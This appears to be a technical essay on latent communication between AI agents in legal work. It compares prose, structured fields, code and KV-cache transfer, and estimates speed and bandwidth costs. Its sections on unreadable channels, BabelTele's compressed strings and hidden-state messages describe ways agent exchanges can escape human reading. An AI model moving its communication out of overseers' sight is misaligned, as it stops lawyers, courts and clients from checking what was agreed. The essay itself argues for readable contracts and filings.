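# Machine-to-Machine Communication in Legal Work and the Need for Readable Contracts and Court Filings

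## The channels agents can use and the documents law requires

Machine-to-machine communication in legal work is the exchange of information between AI agents that review, draft, negotiate or litigate over legal documents. An agent here is a software system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps with limited supervision. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what such systems may do, describes the usual design as a language model with tools, which are functions that fetch information (such as reading an email) or change something in the world (such as making a bank transfer). A control program runs the model and tools in a loop. On each pass, it gives the model the task and the history so far, and the model either selects the next tool or ends the task. Building software this way does not make it an "agent" in the legal sense, which is someone with authority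 to bind another person.

Law firms have begun to use such systems. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey, lists contract review, drafting and the negotiation of deal terms among the core transactional tasks, and mentions international firms that work with AI companies on agents for reviewing loan documents. Agents on opposite sides of a deal are newer. The procurement software company Keelvar reports in *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* that the first machine-to-machine negotiations on its platform took place in December 2025, and that suppliers' agents took part in over 1,400 purchasing events a month by July 2026. These are the vendor's own figures, and most of the activity is in frequent purchases with formulaic prices, which differ considerably from a supply contract with lawyers on both sides. In *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку* (November 2026),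 the journalist Осипов reported a cross-border deal between a Russian and an Indian agent, the first of its kind in Russia.

Agents mostly talk to each other in human language because that is what language models produce. Whether they should do so depends partly on how the models work.

### How a language model reads and writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. Very roughly, 10,000 tokens equal 7,500 English words. The model reads a message by processing all of its tokens at once, which engineers call prefill. It writes by decoding, which takes one pass through the whole network for each token, and each pass can start only after the previous token has been produced.

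Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, timed prefill and decoding on a laptop chip with a small model. Prefilling a 3,774-token document took 14.71 seconds, or about 4 milliseconds per token, while a single decoding step afterwards took 296 milliseconds. Data-centre hardware is far faster, but decoding a token still takes longer there than prefilling one. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, explains why. Each decoding step has to fetch the model's weights and stored data about every earlier token from memory to produce one new token. Prefill spreads that work over the whole message.

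When one agent sends another a prose message, the sender uses compute to decode it and the receiver uses compute to prefill it. Liu (2026) calls this round trip the "language bottleneck" in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of ways to avoid it.

In the meantime, the model holds numbers. A model is a stack of layers, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Inside each layer, the model also computes a key and a value for every token. Very loosely, the model uses a token's key to determine whether that token is relevant to a later one, and uses its value if it is. The model stores these keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to reread its input. Latent communication means passing such internal numbers to another model without first turning them into text.

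Caches are big. The number of bytes per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number,

where the 2 covers keys plus values, and a head is one of several parallel sets of them within a layer. For Llama 3.1 8B that gives 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, the figure in *KV-LTM* (2026), a paper on using stored caches as memory for personal assistants. A 10,000-token contract therefore takes up about 1.3 gigabytes. On Llama 3.3 70B it takes 3.3 gigabytes, and on the largest Llama 3.1 about 5.2, at the 516 kilobytes per token that *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) lists. As plain text the same contract would fit into 50 kilobytes or so. Designs differ, though. DeepSeek-V2 stores a compressed version, and Singh's figure of 69,120 bytes per token brings the contract down to 0.7 gigabytes, which is still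 over ten thousand times the text.

A cache is much larger than the document it is computed from, but it adds no information. Zhang proposes that publishers sell ready-made caches so that other people's agents can skip prefill, but concedes that a cache follows mechanically from the text and the model, and works only with the model and number format that produced it. An agent that hands over the cache of everything it has read and drafted, however, gives the receiver material that a short message would have left out, possibly including material that the sender's client would rather keep private.

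### One late-delivery term in four channels

Suppose a manufacturer buys equipment from a supplier, and the two companies' agents negotiate a supply agreement of about 10,000 tokens. One term covers late delivery. Its figures come from *Late Delivery and Penalty*, a sample clause from the Accord Project, an open-source group that builds contract templates for both lawyers and software.

A channel is the form in which one agent passes information to another. In prose, the term runs roughly like this:

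> The Seller pays the Buyer 10.5% of the value of the late equipment for every 2 days of delay, up to 55%. Part of a day counts as a whole day. Force majeure (an event outside the parties' control) excuses the payment. Once the delay exceeds 15 days, the Buyer may end the contract.

A structured message puts the same facts into fields whose names and meanings both sides settled beforehand:

```
late_delivery:
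  penalty_percent: 10.5
  per_days: 2
  cap_percent: 55
  part_day_counts_as: full_day
  force_majeure_excuses: yes
  buyer_may_end_after_days: 15
```

Software can act on this without interpreting a sentence, and a person can still read it, but it omits anything that has no field. For example, in Boeing's *Liquidated Damages for Late Delivery (Variable)* (2018), both parties acknowledge that the sum is a good-faith estimate of the buyer's loss and "shall not be construed, as a penalty". Common-law courts may refuse to enforce a sum that they regard as a penalty, so this acknowledgment can affect whether the clause is enforced. A field named `penalty_percent` cannot record it and, if anything, suggests that the sum is a penalty. Someone could add a field for the acknowledgment, but they would first have to recognize the need for one.

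Code turns the term into instructions that a computer can run:

```
periods       = days_late / 2
penalty       = min(periods * 0.105, 0.55) * value
may_terminate = days_late > 15
```

The code is more precise than the prose, and the extra precision is itself a term of the deal. If the seller delivers equipment worth $200,000 nine days late, the code counts four and a half periods and charges 47.25%, or $94,500. The prose allows that reading, but it also allows counting only complete two-day periods ($84,000) or counting each period as soon as it begins ($105,000). The rule about part-days doesn't settle the question, because the delay is a whole number of days.

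Code also does not always match the prose it implements. *Template Structure*, a page of the Accord Project's documentation, includes a program that departs from its clause. The program has no step for rounding part of a day up. In a case of force majeure, it sets the penalty to zero but lets the buyer terminate at once, although the clause allows termination only after a delay of more than 15 days. It also counts the delay up to the moment the program runs, so a buyer who ran it a month after a delivery that came one day late would collect the full 55%.

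*Smart Legal Contracts* (Shadab, 2018), a slide deck from the same project, shows a sample run that appears to have that last fault. Goods worth 200 arrive 25 minutes late, and the program returns a penalty of 110.00000000000001 and a right to terminate. Under the prose version, the penalty for one late day could be at most 21. This is demonstration code, too little to judge the whole approach by. Still, people can find the mismatch because both versions are human-readable, meaning a person with suitable training can understand them without the model that produced them.

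The remaining channel, internal model state, fails that test. If the late-delivery clause is 100 tokens long, it becomes 13 megabytes of numbers in a Llama 3.1 8B cache. None of those numbers is labeled "10.5%", and a lawyer could not read the clause from a printout of them.

Text is not always readable either. The arxiviq newsletter article *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* describes BabelTele, a method by Zhu and colleagues. Models compress text into dense strings of symbols and mixed languages that other models can use but people cannot read. According to the newsletter, this shortens text by up to 72.1% while keeping 99.5% of the meaning. A company rule that its agents must "communicate in text" would allow such messages.

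### Where information passes in the supply deal

The nine-day delay ends in a lawsuit, with the seller offering $84,000 and the buyer claiming $105,000. Between the first draft and the judgment, information passes at five places:

1. Inside one side's system. The buyer's agents hand each other work: one reads past contracts and checks prices, another drafts.
2. Between the sides, as offers and counter-offers travel from the buyer's agent to the seller's.
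3. In the contract, which binds both companies and which people on each side may have to approve.
4. In the filing, meaning a document that a party submits to a court. The first one here is the buyer's complaint. The judge and the seller's lawyers have to work from it, and in most courts the public can see it too.
5. In the record of what the agents exchanged, which starts to matter when someone asks who proposed "every 2 days" and what the other side took it to mean.

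On an ordinary day, nobody may read what passes at the first of these places. Nobody can say that of the complaint.

### Two views of human language between agents

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* that agents communicate less well because they use a medium designed for people. A model's internal state is a long list of continuous numbers. To send a message, the model converts that state into a string of tokens, but many different states can produce the same string. The receiver builds its own state from the string, and this almost never matches the sender's. Over several rounds the differences add up, until agents disagree about what the task is or who does which part. Older agent systems used formal languages such as KQML, which fixed the preconditions and effects of each type of message. Newer protocols such as A2A and MCP standardise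 the format of messages, but Zhou and colleagues argue that they still depend on human language for the content.

According to Liu, the choice of one token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, whereas a typical hidden state has a raw capacity above 40,000 bits. Du, Wang and colleagues also criticize this narrowing in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, and some experiments report gains in speed or quality from skipping the text. But the bit count overstates the advantage of latent communication, because a message has many tokens, as Liu points out, and capacity is not the same as useful content. At a given moment, the seller's agent may need only one percentage from the buyer's agent. Information is lost when many states collapse into one sentence, but that doesn't show that anyone needed it.

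The Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Inter-Agent Protocols and Machine Commerce* extends the argument to the contract itself. It calls the natural-language contract "a human artifact", which exists because people need to read terms and argue over them. According to the essay, companies run by software would need contracts that agents can parse, check against their own policies and commit to without ambiguity, possibly thousands of times a day. The argument has some merit, since nobody is going to read thousands of contracts a day, and the code above gives one answer for the ninth day where the prose gives three. But the essay also calls for these contracts to be legally valid, and people still decide what is valid.

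The opposing view is that the people who bear a contract's consequences need to be able to read it, even if prose is slower and less compact. A contract moves money from one company to another, so officers of both have to know what they agreed to. In a dispute, a judge has to decide what the ninth day costs, and needs a readable text to do so. If the agreement existed only as a KV cache, an expert could run the model and show the court the output, but the court would then be interpreting that output rather than the agreement itself. The expert would also need the exact model, and a supply agreement may well outlast the model's time in service. An insurer or regulator who has to assign responsibility afterwards would face the same problem.

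Some current practice fits this view, at least at the point of approval. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* describes AI that negotiates with suppliers for the shipping company Maersk, while a human expert approves the final agreement. The Accord Project divides the work similarly. Lawyers draft the legal text and courts interpret it, while computers process the data model and attached code. The project cites the Law Commission of England and Wales, which concluded in 2021 that existing law can accommodate such contracts.

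Both views can be right, because they may concern different places in the workflow. People need to see the contract and the complaint, and Zhou and colleagues themselves grant natural language "irreplaceable advantages" where people deal with the system. Liu expects latent communication to work better when the agents are tightly coupled, no user needs to see the message, the models share a representation (or engineers can align them), and delay matters. The buyer's own agents could meet all of those conditions. The buyer's agent and the seller's often will not, since the two companies may run different models.

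For exchanges across an organisational boundary that require an audit trail, Liu suggests a hybrid in which a short visible text states the commitment and a latent payload, cryptographically bound to that text, carries the detail. This leaves open what happens when the text and payload disagree, the same problem that arises with the Accord clause and its code. The main conflict between the two views is over the contract. If a court reads the prose as $84,000 and the code charges $94,500, one has to override the other, and the software may have moved the money before the court rules.

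## Estimating what a machine channel could save

Before a company gives up readable messages for speed, it helps to estimate how much time it would save. Suppose the agents in the supply deal exchange 100 messages of 500 tokens, one after another, on a service that decodes 50 tokens a second. Writing the messages takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A channel four times as fast needs 250 seconds, so it saves 12.5 minutes.

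A fourfold speedup is a reasonable starting estimate. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had agents pass KV caches to each other instead of text, and whole runs finished 4 to 4.3 times faster. They tested maths, science, commonsense and coding problems, but not legal work.

What 12.5 minutes is worth depends on the rest of the run. If the negotiation also waits five eight-hour days for people to approve terms, the faster channel saves about 0.5% of the total. If no person takes part and everything is over in 30 minutes, the same saving cuts the run to 17.5 minutes, which is about 1.7 times faster. Engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law:

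speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

| | p | s = 4 | s = 24 | Messages take no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five days of approvals | 0.7% | 1.005 | 1.007 | 1.007 |
| Automated 30-minute run | 56% | 1.71 | 2.14 | 2.25 |

The figure of 24 is the largest reduction in communication time that Du and colleagues report, for messages compressed to eight latent steps. It makes almost no difference to the first row, because the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however fast the channel gets.

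By the same formula, a run can become four times faster only if the improved part took at least 75% of its time, so generating text must have taken most of the time in Zou and colleagues' experiments. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a database or a lawyer will speed up far less.

The time saved also depends on decoding speed. At 200 tokens a second, the 100 messages take about four minutes, and the faster channel saves three minutes. On the laptop that Zhang timed, at 296 milliseconds per token, the messages take just over four hours, and the faster channel saves three hours.

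### Where the time goes in legal work

Five days is an assumption, but the little evidence available suggests it isn't pessimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Deal Velocity, Not Billable Hours*, the founders of Crosby, a law firm that uses AI to negotiate commercial contracts, say their median review time is a little under an hour. They also describe deals going back and forth five or six times, and saving "a whole week" by avoiding one such turn. The founders sell this service, and their clients are fast-growing technology companies, so these figures may not apply to an equipment purchase.

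Taken at face value, though, they imply that five turns take about five hours of review in five working weeks, or 2.5% of the time. Instant reviews would make the deal 1.03 times faster. Removing one of the five turns would make it 1.25 times faster and save 40 working hours, 192 times the 12.5 minutes the faster channel would save. According to the founders, a good way to remove a turn is to explain a proposed change well enough that the other side accepts it. That explanation has to be readable, at least as long as people on the other side make the decision.

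In the lawsuit over the nine-day delay, court rules determine much of the timing. Under the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a defendant normally has 21 days after service to answer a complaint, and each side normally has 30 days to answer the other's written questions. The seller's lawyers can respond sooner, but 12.5 minutes is 0.04% of the 21-day limit.

The case for a faster channel is much stronger where nobody waits for approval, as in frequent purchases with formulaic prices. A company that ran 1,000 such negotiations a month, each with the 100 messages we assumed, would avoid 208 hours of decoding a month. The hardware saving would be smaller than this figure suggests, because a server decodes many messages at once, but it could still be worthwhile.

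### How much of an agent's work is communication

Even in a fully automated run, messages may account for less than the 56% assumed above. *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (2026) breaks down token use in a system where an orchestrator decides which agent acts next. Across three puzzles, the agents' problem-solving took 46% to 56% of all tokens, and routing work between them took 17% to 25%. If time were proportional to token use, a channel that eliminated routing would speed up such a system by at most a third.

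Agents also read more than they write, because later agents process earlier agents' messages as part of their input. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites measurements of two to three input tokens for every output token in multi-agent systems, and concludes that loading context is the main cost. Loading context accounts for most of the tokens, but not necessarily most of the time. On Zhang's laptop, writing a token took about 76 times as long as reading one, so even with three input tokens for every output token, writing would take 96% of the time.

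Reading can also take longer than writing. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked eight models working as coding agents on 500 software problems, with four runs per problem. The agents used on the order of 1,000 times more tokens than a chat about code or a single reasoning task, and input tokens drove the cost. According to the survey, the study's ratio of input to output tokens was over 150 to one. At the laptop's speeds, reading would then take two thirds of the time, unless the system kept the cache from the previous step.

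The study tested single agents writing software, so it doesn't show how many tokens a contract negotiation needs. A budget based on one trial would probably be unreliable, because token use could differ by up to 30 times between two runs on the same problem, although the highest of four runs was typically about double the lowest. Runs that used more tokens weren't more accurate. They tended to view and edit the same files repeatedly, and in the models that used more tokens, around half of all file actions were repeats.

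A latent channel doesn't stop an agent from opening the same file twice, but better instructions or shorter messages might. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) proposes that agents share only their actions, the facts those actions rest on and any reusable results, and keep their deliberation out of the common history. Agents can follow this proposal while still communicating in text.

Switching to another model can save more time than changing the channel. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack*, Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) gave three agents different Wikipedia pages to read and a fourth agent a question to answer from their messages. Sending selected internal state instead of text made the median task 1.3 to 8 times faster, depending on the model. The largest speedup was for Ministral 3 14B, from 1,537 seconds to 193. But Nemotron Nano 2 12B took only 131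 seconds with text, and was exactly as accurate as Ministral with text. Ministral answered more questions correctly with internal state than either model did with text.

### What the message weighs

So far the estimate has treated sending a message as free. For text, it nearly is. For a KV cache, the size formula given earlier applies, and a model with 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs

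2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token.

This is the figure for Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Rossi and colleagues used. The smaller Qwen3-4B has the same dimensions. When Zhang saved its cache for a 3,774-token document, the file was about 557 megabytes, which matches the formula. The cache for the 10,000-token supply contract takes up 1.47 gigabytes, nearly 30,000 times the contract's 50 kilobytes of text.

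The transfer time depends on where the two agents run. The first three speeds below come from *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026), and the last comes from Rossi and colleagues.

| Connection | Speed | Time for the contract's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips in one server | 900 GB/s | 1.6 milliseconds |
| Between servers in a data centre | 50 GB/s | 29 milliseconds |
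| Between data centres | 12.5 GB/s | 118 milliseconds |
| Wi-Fi at 300 megabits per second | 0.0375 GB/s | 39 seconds |

The text would cross the Wi-Fi link in about a millisecond. If each of the 100 messages carried the whole cache over that link, sending them would take 65 minutes, almost four times as long as writing them out in prose. Latent communication saves computing but can cost bandwidth, and Liu states the condition for coming out ahead:

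time saved > set-up + size / bandwidth + alignment + injection

Alignment means converting the numbers for the receiver's model, and injection means loading them into its computation.

The time saved can be surprisingly small, because the receiver could just read the text itself. Ibrahim (2026), in *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU*, found this out on a production system that stored caches on a separate server for later reuse. Loading the cache of a 16,000-token prompt took 0.88 seconds, while computing it again from the text took 0.31. Ignoring fixed costs, loading wins only if the connection is faster than

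bytes per token × tokens the receiver can read per second,

which came to 2.53 gigabytes a second there. The storage server delivered 1.71 at best. Ibrahim then spread the cache over eight servers and reached 10.76, but each load still carried about a third of a second of overhead. On that system, loading couldn't beat recomputing for prompts under roughly 17,000 tokens at any bandwidth, which rules out our contract. It did spare the processors some work, which helps when they are busy. Ibrahim ran each test once, on one configuration, so the 17,000 shouldn't be treated as a general threshold.

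With slower hardware, a slower link is enough to break even. Zhang's laptop processed about 257 tokens a second. At 147,456 bytes per token, the break-even speed is 38 megabytes a second, almost exactly the Wi-Fi link's speed.

Caches are also getting smaller. In *Q-KVComm*, Kriuk and Ng (2025) compressed the caches of two very small models five to seven times, which would reduce the contract's cache to between 210 and 290 megabytes. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, compares older designs with hybrid models, in which only a few layers keep a cache that grows with the text. With 32,000-token prompts, one installation of an older design produced cache data at 60 gigabits a second, and the hybrids produced it at rates 4 to 13 times lower than comparable older models. The researchers conclude that sending caches between data centres is now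 practical, but only for selected long requests.

The receiving model can also run out of room. When Rossi and colleagues' three agents passed on everything they had read, at least 120,000 tokens in total, Qwen3-8B had too little room left to write an answer on any of the tasks. Their remedy is to send only the parts that bear on the receiver's question. For parts that come straight from a source document, the sender can transmit each token's number in the vocabulary and let the receiver compute the rest. Sending token numbers made messages 75 times smaller than sending one list of internal numbers per token, and cut the transfer over Wi-Fi from 664 milliseconds to 9. But anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn the token numbers back into quotations from the document, so only the sender's own latent steps stay unreadable.

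### Fifteen bits against forty thousand

The comparison between a token's 15 or so bits and a hidden state's 40,000 concerns content rather than speed. Du and colleagues take it from *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). Choosing one token from a vocabulary of V tokens conveys at most log₂ V bits, which is 15 for about 33,000 tokens and 17 for about 150,000. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much as a 15-bit token.

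The arithmetic is right, but a message has many tokens. At 17.2 bits per token, *StateBridge* (2026) puts the limit for 64 tokens at about 1,101 bits. Our 500-token message can carry up to 8,600 bits at that rate, and a text of about 2,400 tokens, or 1,800 words, can carry as many bits as the hidden state.

A model may also be unable to recover all 40,960 bits, since that figure measures storage. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested this for input vectors, the lists of numbers that normally represent one token each. They kept the model fixed and, for each text, adjusted a single vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. Llama-3.2-1B recovered about 2,120 of the 32,768 bits its vector could hold, or 6.5%.

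This is also some of the best evidence for latent communication. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough to reproduce a text of 1,568 tokens, so very dense messages exist, but they are hard to find. Kuratov and colleagues had to run a separate optimisation for every text. They note that ordinary encoders, which skip this step, rarely compress text more than ten times without loss. Optimising each message this way could easily use up the time it was meant to save.

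The gap between theory and measurement is even larger in Zou and colleagues' work. They calculate that latent reasoning on Qwen3-8B could be 377 times as efficient as text, under an assumption about how hidden states represent concepts, but their measured runs were about four times faster. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) also proposes a latent method and argues for it based on capacity, but acknowledges that the usable information depends on the encoder and on what the receiving agent can do with it. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) notes that even content researchers can detect in a latent message may have no effect on the receiver.

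In a negotiation, the receiver often needs very little information. The late-delivery term, for example, has six fields. Suppose the agents have agreed that the penalty can be up to 100% in steps of 0.1 percentage points, the period up to 30 days, the cap a whole percentage, and the termination date within 60 days, and that the other two fields are yes-or-no choices. Picking a value for each field then takes about 30 bits, which two tokens could carry in principle.

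In practice, nobody would write the term in two tokens, because a model might not read it reliably. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), the facts that a model had to remember for a task totaled between 110 and 281 bits, which could in theory fit in 7 to 17 tokens. The shortest natural-language version that the model read reliably needed about 20 tokens per fact. A compact code used 10.5 tokens per fact, but the model made more mistakes reading it.

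## Passing internal model states between agents inside one organisation

In the supply deal, latent communication is most likely to work between the buyer's own agents. The price agent, which reads past contracts, can run on the same model and in the same data centre as the drafting agent, and nobody outside the company takes part in the exchange.

### Sending a message or reusing a cache

Suppose both agents need to read a 10,000-token agreement from last year. Once the price agent has read it, the system can save the KV cache and load it for the drafting agent, which then doesn't have to process the agreement itself. This saves time, but no message passes between the agents, and anyone who wants to know what is in the cache can read the agreement.

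If the price agent works out that 10.5% is the usual penalty and passes on this conclusion as internal numbers, those numbers are a message that has no text version. Liu distinguishes such messages from cache reuse, and notes that avoiding repeated prefill isn't evidence that agents have found a more expressive way to communicate.

Cache reuse can also speed up messages written in ordinary text. In RelayCaching, one of the methods Liu covers, the sender writes its message in words and the receiver gets the cache that the sender's model built while writing. The system reuses over 80% of the cache and recomputes only the parts that don't fit the receiver's prompt, so the receiver's first token arrives up to 4.7 times sooner. The sender still has to write every token, which is often the slower step, but a lawyer can read the message afterwards. A company that wants some extra speed while keeping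 messages readable could start with RelayCaching.

### Blended tokens: CIPHER

To read a token, a language model looks up its embedding, a list of numbers, in a table covering the model's whole vocabulary. To write one, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary and picks one. Suppose that for the usual penalty rate, the price agent gives "10" a probability of 60% and "12" a probability of 40%. A text message will contain only one of the two, and it won't show the drafting agent that the probabilities were close unless the price agent uses more tokens to explain that.

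CIPHER, which Pham and colleagues proposed in 2023, skips the choice. The sender passes on an average of the embeddings, weighted by probability:

blended embedding = 0.6 × embedding("10") + 0.4 × embedding("12")

The receiver adds each blended token to its prompt as if it were an ordinary token. CIPHER requires no training, but both models must use the same embedding table. According to Liu, it did better than debates in ordinary text on several reasoning and question-answering tests, though its gains were modest compared with those of methods that pass caches. It doesn't save writing time, because the sender still makes a full pass through the network for every blended token.

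### Hidden states: Interlat

Interlat, the method that Du and colleagues tested, replaces the words of a message with hidden states. The sender writes a plan as usual, and the system saves the last-layer hidden state used to pick each token. A small trained network called an adapter rescales these states. The receiver takes them as input in place of embeddings, after its task description and between two markers for the start and end of the message.

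A receiver can't use hidden states without training. When the researchers removed the adapter, the share of tasks completed fell from 70% to 4%. They trained the receiver to do the task, to keep its predictions close to those it would make from a text version of the plan, and to respond differently when the message belonged to another task. For about the first 2,000 training steps, the receiver responded the same way whether the message belonged to the right task or another one, and then it quite suddenly learned to distinguish them.

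The main test was ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the receiver has 20 steps to complete a task. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, receivers using Interlat's hidden states completed 70.5% of the benchmark's "seen" tasks and 65.4% of its "unseen" ones, compared with 67.1% and 64.9% for receivers fine-tuned on the full plans in text. On MATH, a set of competition problems, text scored higher overall (38.4% against 36.9%), and Interlat was slightly ahead only on the hardest level.

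Communication became faster only when the message was compressed, because until then the sender still produced the whole plan. Du and colleagues trained a second sender to feed each hidden state back into the model as the next input, producing a short run of states without choosing any words. With eight states, the message took 0.20 seconds to produce, compared with 9.19 seconds for the full plan. The untrained sender took 0.39 seconds, which gives the figure of 24 times faster. Both comparisons are with Interlat's own full-length message, not with a short text.

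The short messages were also worse. Receivers that got eight states from the trained sender completed 66.4% of seen tasks and 60.5% of unseen ones. The unseen-task rate was about four points below text and slightly below the 62.2% that receivers reached without any communication. So Interlat could be more accurate than text or much faster than its own full-length version, but no single message length achieved both.

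The full-length messages did carry information. When Du and colleagues gave the receiver a message from another task, its success rate on seen tasks dropped from 70.5% to 61.4%, about the same as with no message. Some of that drop comes from the training, which explicitly rewarded the receiver for responding differently to the wrong message.

### Caches between copies of one model: LatentMAS

LatentMAS, the method behind the fourfold speed-up that Zou and colleagues reported, needs no training. In its sequential form, four copies of one model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

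1. The planner reads the question and its instructions, which fills its KV cache.
2. It then reasons without words. The system takes the last hidden state, converts it into something that resembles an embedding, and feeds it back in as the next input. Accuracy was best at about 40 to 80 such steps.
3. The system places the planner's cache, layer by layer, in front of the critic's. The critic can now draw on everything in it as though it had processed that material itself.
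4. The critic and the refiner do the same in turn, and the solver writes the answer in text.

The conversion in step 2 is necessary because hidden states leave the model at the top and embeddings enter at the bottom. The model has a matrix W_in of embeddings and a matrix W_out that turns hidden states into token scores. The system computes the conversion once from these:

W_a ≈ W_out⁺ W_in

Here W_out⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to running W_out backwards. The conversion raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three tasks.

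Zou and colleagues also prove that the handover is lossless, meaning that the next agent produces the same output from the cache as it would if it received the previous agent's internal output directly. The proof covers the accuracy of the transfer, not of the content. If the price agent misread last year's penalty rate, the mistake passes to the drafting agent unchanged.

The method's advertised accuracy gain of up to 14.6% is over a single model working alone. The average gain over agents in the same roles that pass text was 2.8% in the sequential arrangement and 4.6% in a hierarchical one, where specialists report to a summariser.

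MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, is the closest of the nine benchmarks to professional work. A single Qwen3-14B answered 64.7% correctly in 1,360 seconds. The text agents reached 80.3% but took 4,142 seconds, while the latent agents reached 80.7% in 1,420. This is a strong result for the channel, since the latent agents kept the accuracy gained by working as a group and took only 60 seconds longer than the single model. The results were less favourable on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With Qwen3-8B, the latent agents took 703 seconds, compared with 266 for the single model, and were marginally less accurate than the text agents.

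The cache grows at every handover. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes each agent as passing on the memory it inherited, the cache of what it read and the cache of its own latent steps, so the solver holds everything the planner saw. To reduce this load, the paper proposes passing on only the most important layers. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) instead compresses the cache at each handover. In the earlier CacheBack experiment with Wikipedia pages, senders passed on only the parts relevant to the receiver's question. Compressed caches have matched or beaten full ones on several benchmarks, so the size of a latent message is a poor guide to its usefulness.

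### Translating between different models

If the price agent and the drafting agent run on different models, one can't simply load the other's cache. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a translator for this case. Both models first read the same text. The system matches up their tokens, which may divide words differently, and pairs their layers starting from the last. For each pair of layers, the translator takes both caches and computes a correction to the receiver's:

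new cache = receiver's cache + correction(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

A switch in each layer, also learned in training, determines whether the correction applies there. Training changes only the translator, not the two models, and uses 500,000 examples of general instructions and answers. Keeping the receiver's own cache was essential. When the researchers replaced it with a translation of the sender's, average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests was 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The full method averaged 48.0%.

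In one timing test, two small Qwen models took 1,596 milliseconds per question when they communicated by text, including 1,312 to write an 80-token message. Merging the caches instead brought the total to 445 milliseconds, including 90 for the merge.

It is less clear that the receiver gained knowledge from the other model. Fu and colleagues ran the method with two copies of the same 0.6-billion-parameter model, so the sender had no knowledge that the receiver lacked. Average accuracy over the four tests was 46.4%, compared with 41.5% when the receiver was fine-tuned without a sender and 48.0% when the sender was a different model. About three quarters of the gain over fine-tuning alone therefore remained when the sender and receiver were copies of the same model.

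Cache-to-Cache also did better than text on long documents. On inputs of more than 8,000 tokens, a range that includes the supply contract, the receiver scored 30.7 with caches, 25.6 with text and 26.0 alone. The researchers trained these translators on other examples from the same benchmark.

The method requires both models to read the same text, which is a drawback for the buyer, who has a price agent so that the drafting agent doesn't have to read old contracts. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) drops this requirement. Its system condenses the sender's whole cache into one summary key and one summary value for each head in each layer, and uses these to correct the receiver's cache. For the model used in the paper, the summary takes up about 115 kilobytes, the size of a single token's cache, however much the sender has read. On multiple-choice questions where both models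 read the same text, a 13-megabyte version of the system's translator was more accurate than Cache-to-Cache's 956-megabyte one.

The test of the summaries used HotpotQA questions that need facts from two paragraphs. Each of two small models got one of the necessary paragraphs and four irrelevant ones. The receiving model gave exactly the right answer to 25.3% of questions with the summary and 20.5% with a text message of up to 200 tokens.

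But a receiver given all ten paragraphs scored only 16.8%. A summary of half the paragraphs can't contain more facts than all ten, so the translator's training on about 70,000 similar questions must have helped in some other way, probably by teaching the receiver how to answer them. The text system had no such training. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this training from the transfer of information.

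Khare avoided training altogether in the autumn of 2026. In Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, the method is an average of two caches:

new cache = θ × sender's cache + (1 − θ) × receiver's cache

This is possible because Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B happen to have caches of the same shape. Both models read the same question, and θ sets the sender's share. When the 8B model was the sender and θ was about one half, the 4B model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, rose from 78.0% to 86.6%, compared with 83.8% using text messages. When the 4B model was the sender, text messages gave higher accuracy on all four tests.

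Two caches with the same shape aren't necessarily interchangeable. When the 8B model used only the 4B model's cache, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 91.2% to 39.2%. Averaging should also be compared with the simpler option of using the larger model alone. The 8B model scored 85.0% on OpenBookQA and took practically the same time as the combined system.

### Comparing the results with text

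| Method | Models | Test | Text | Latent | Time for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlat, full length (Du and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld, unseen tasks | 64.9% | 65.4% | not compared with text |
| LatentMAS (Zou and colleagues) | four copies of Qwen3-14B | MedQA | 80.3% | 80.7% | 2.9 times faster |
| Cache-to-Cache (Fu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU-Redux, general knowledge | 41.0% | 42.9% | 3.8 times faster |
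| Latent Cache Flow (Rossi and colleagues) | two copies of Qwen3-0.6B | HotpotQA, exact answers | 20.5% | 25.3% | 5.3 times faster |
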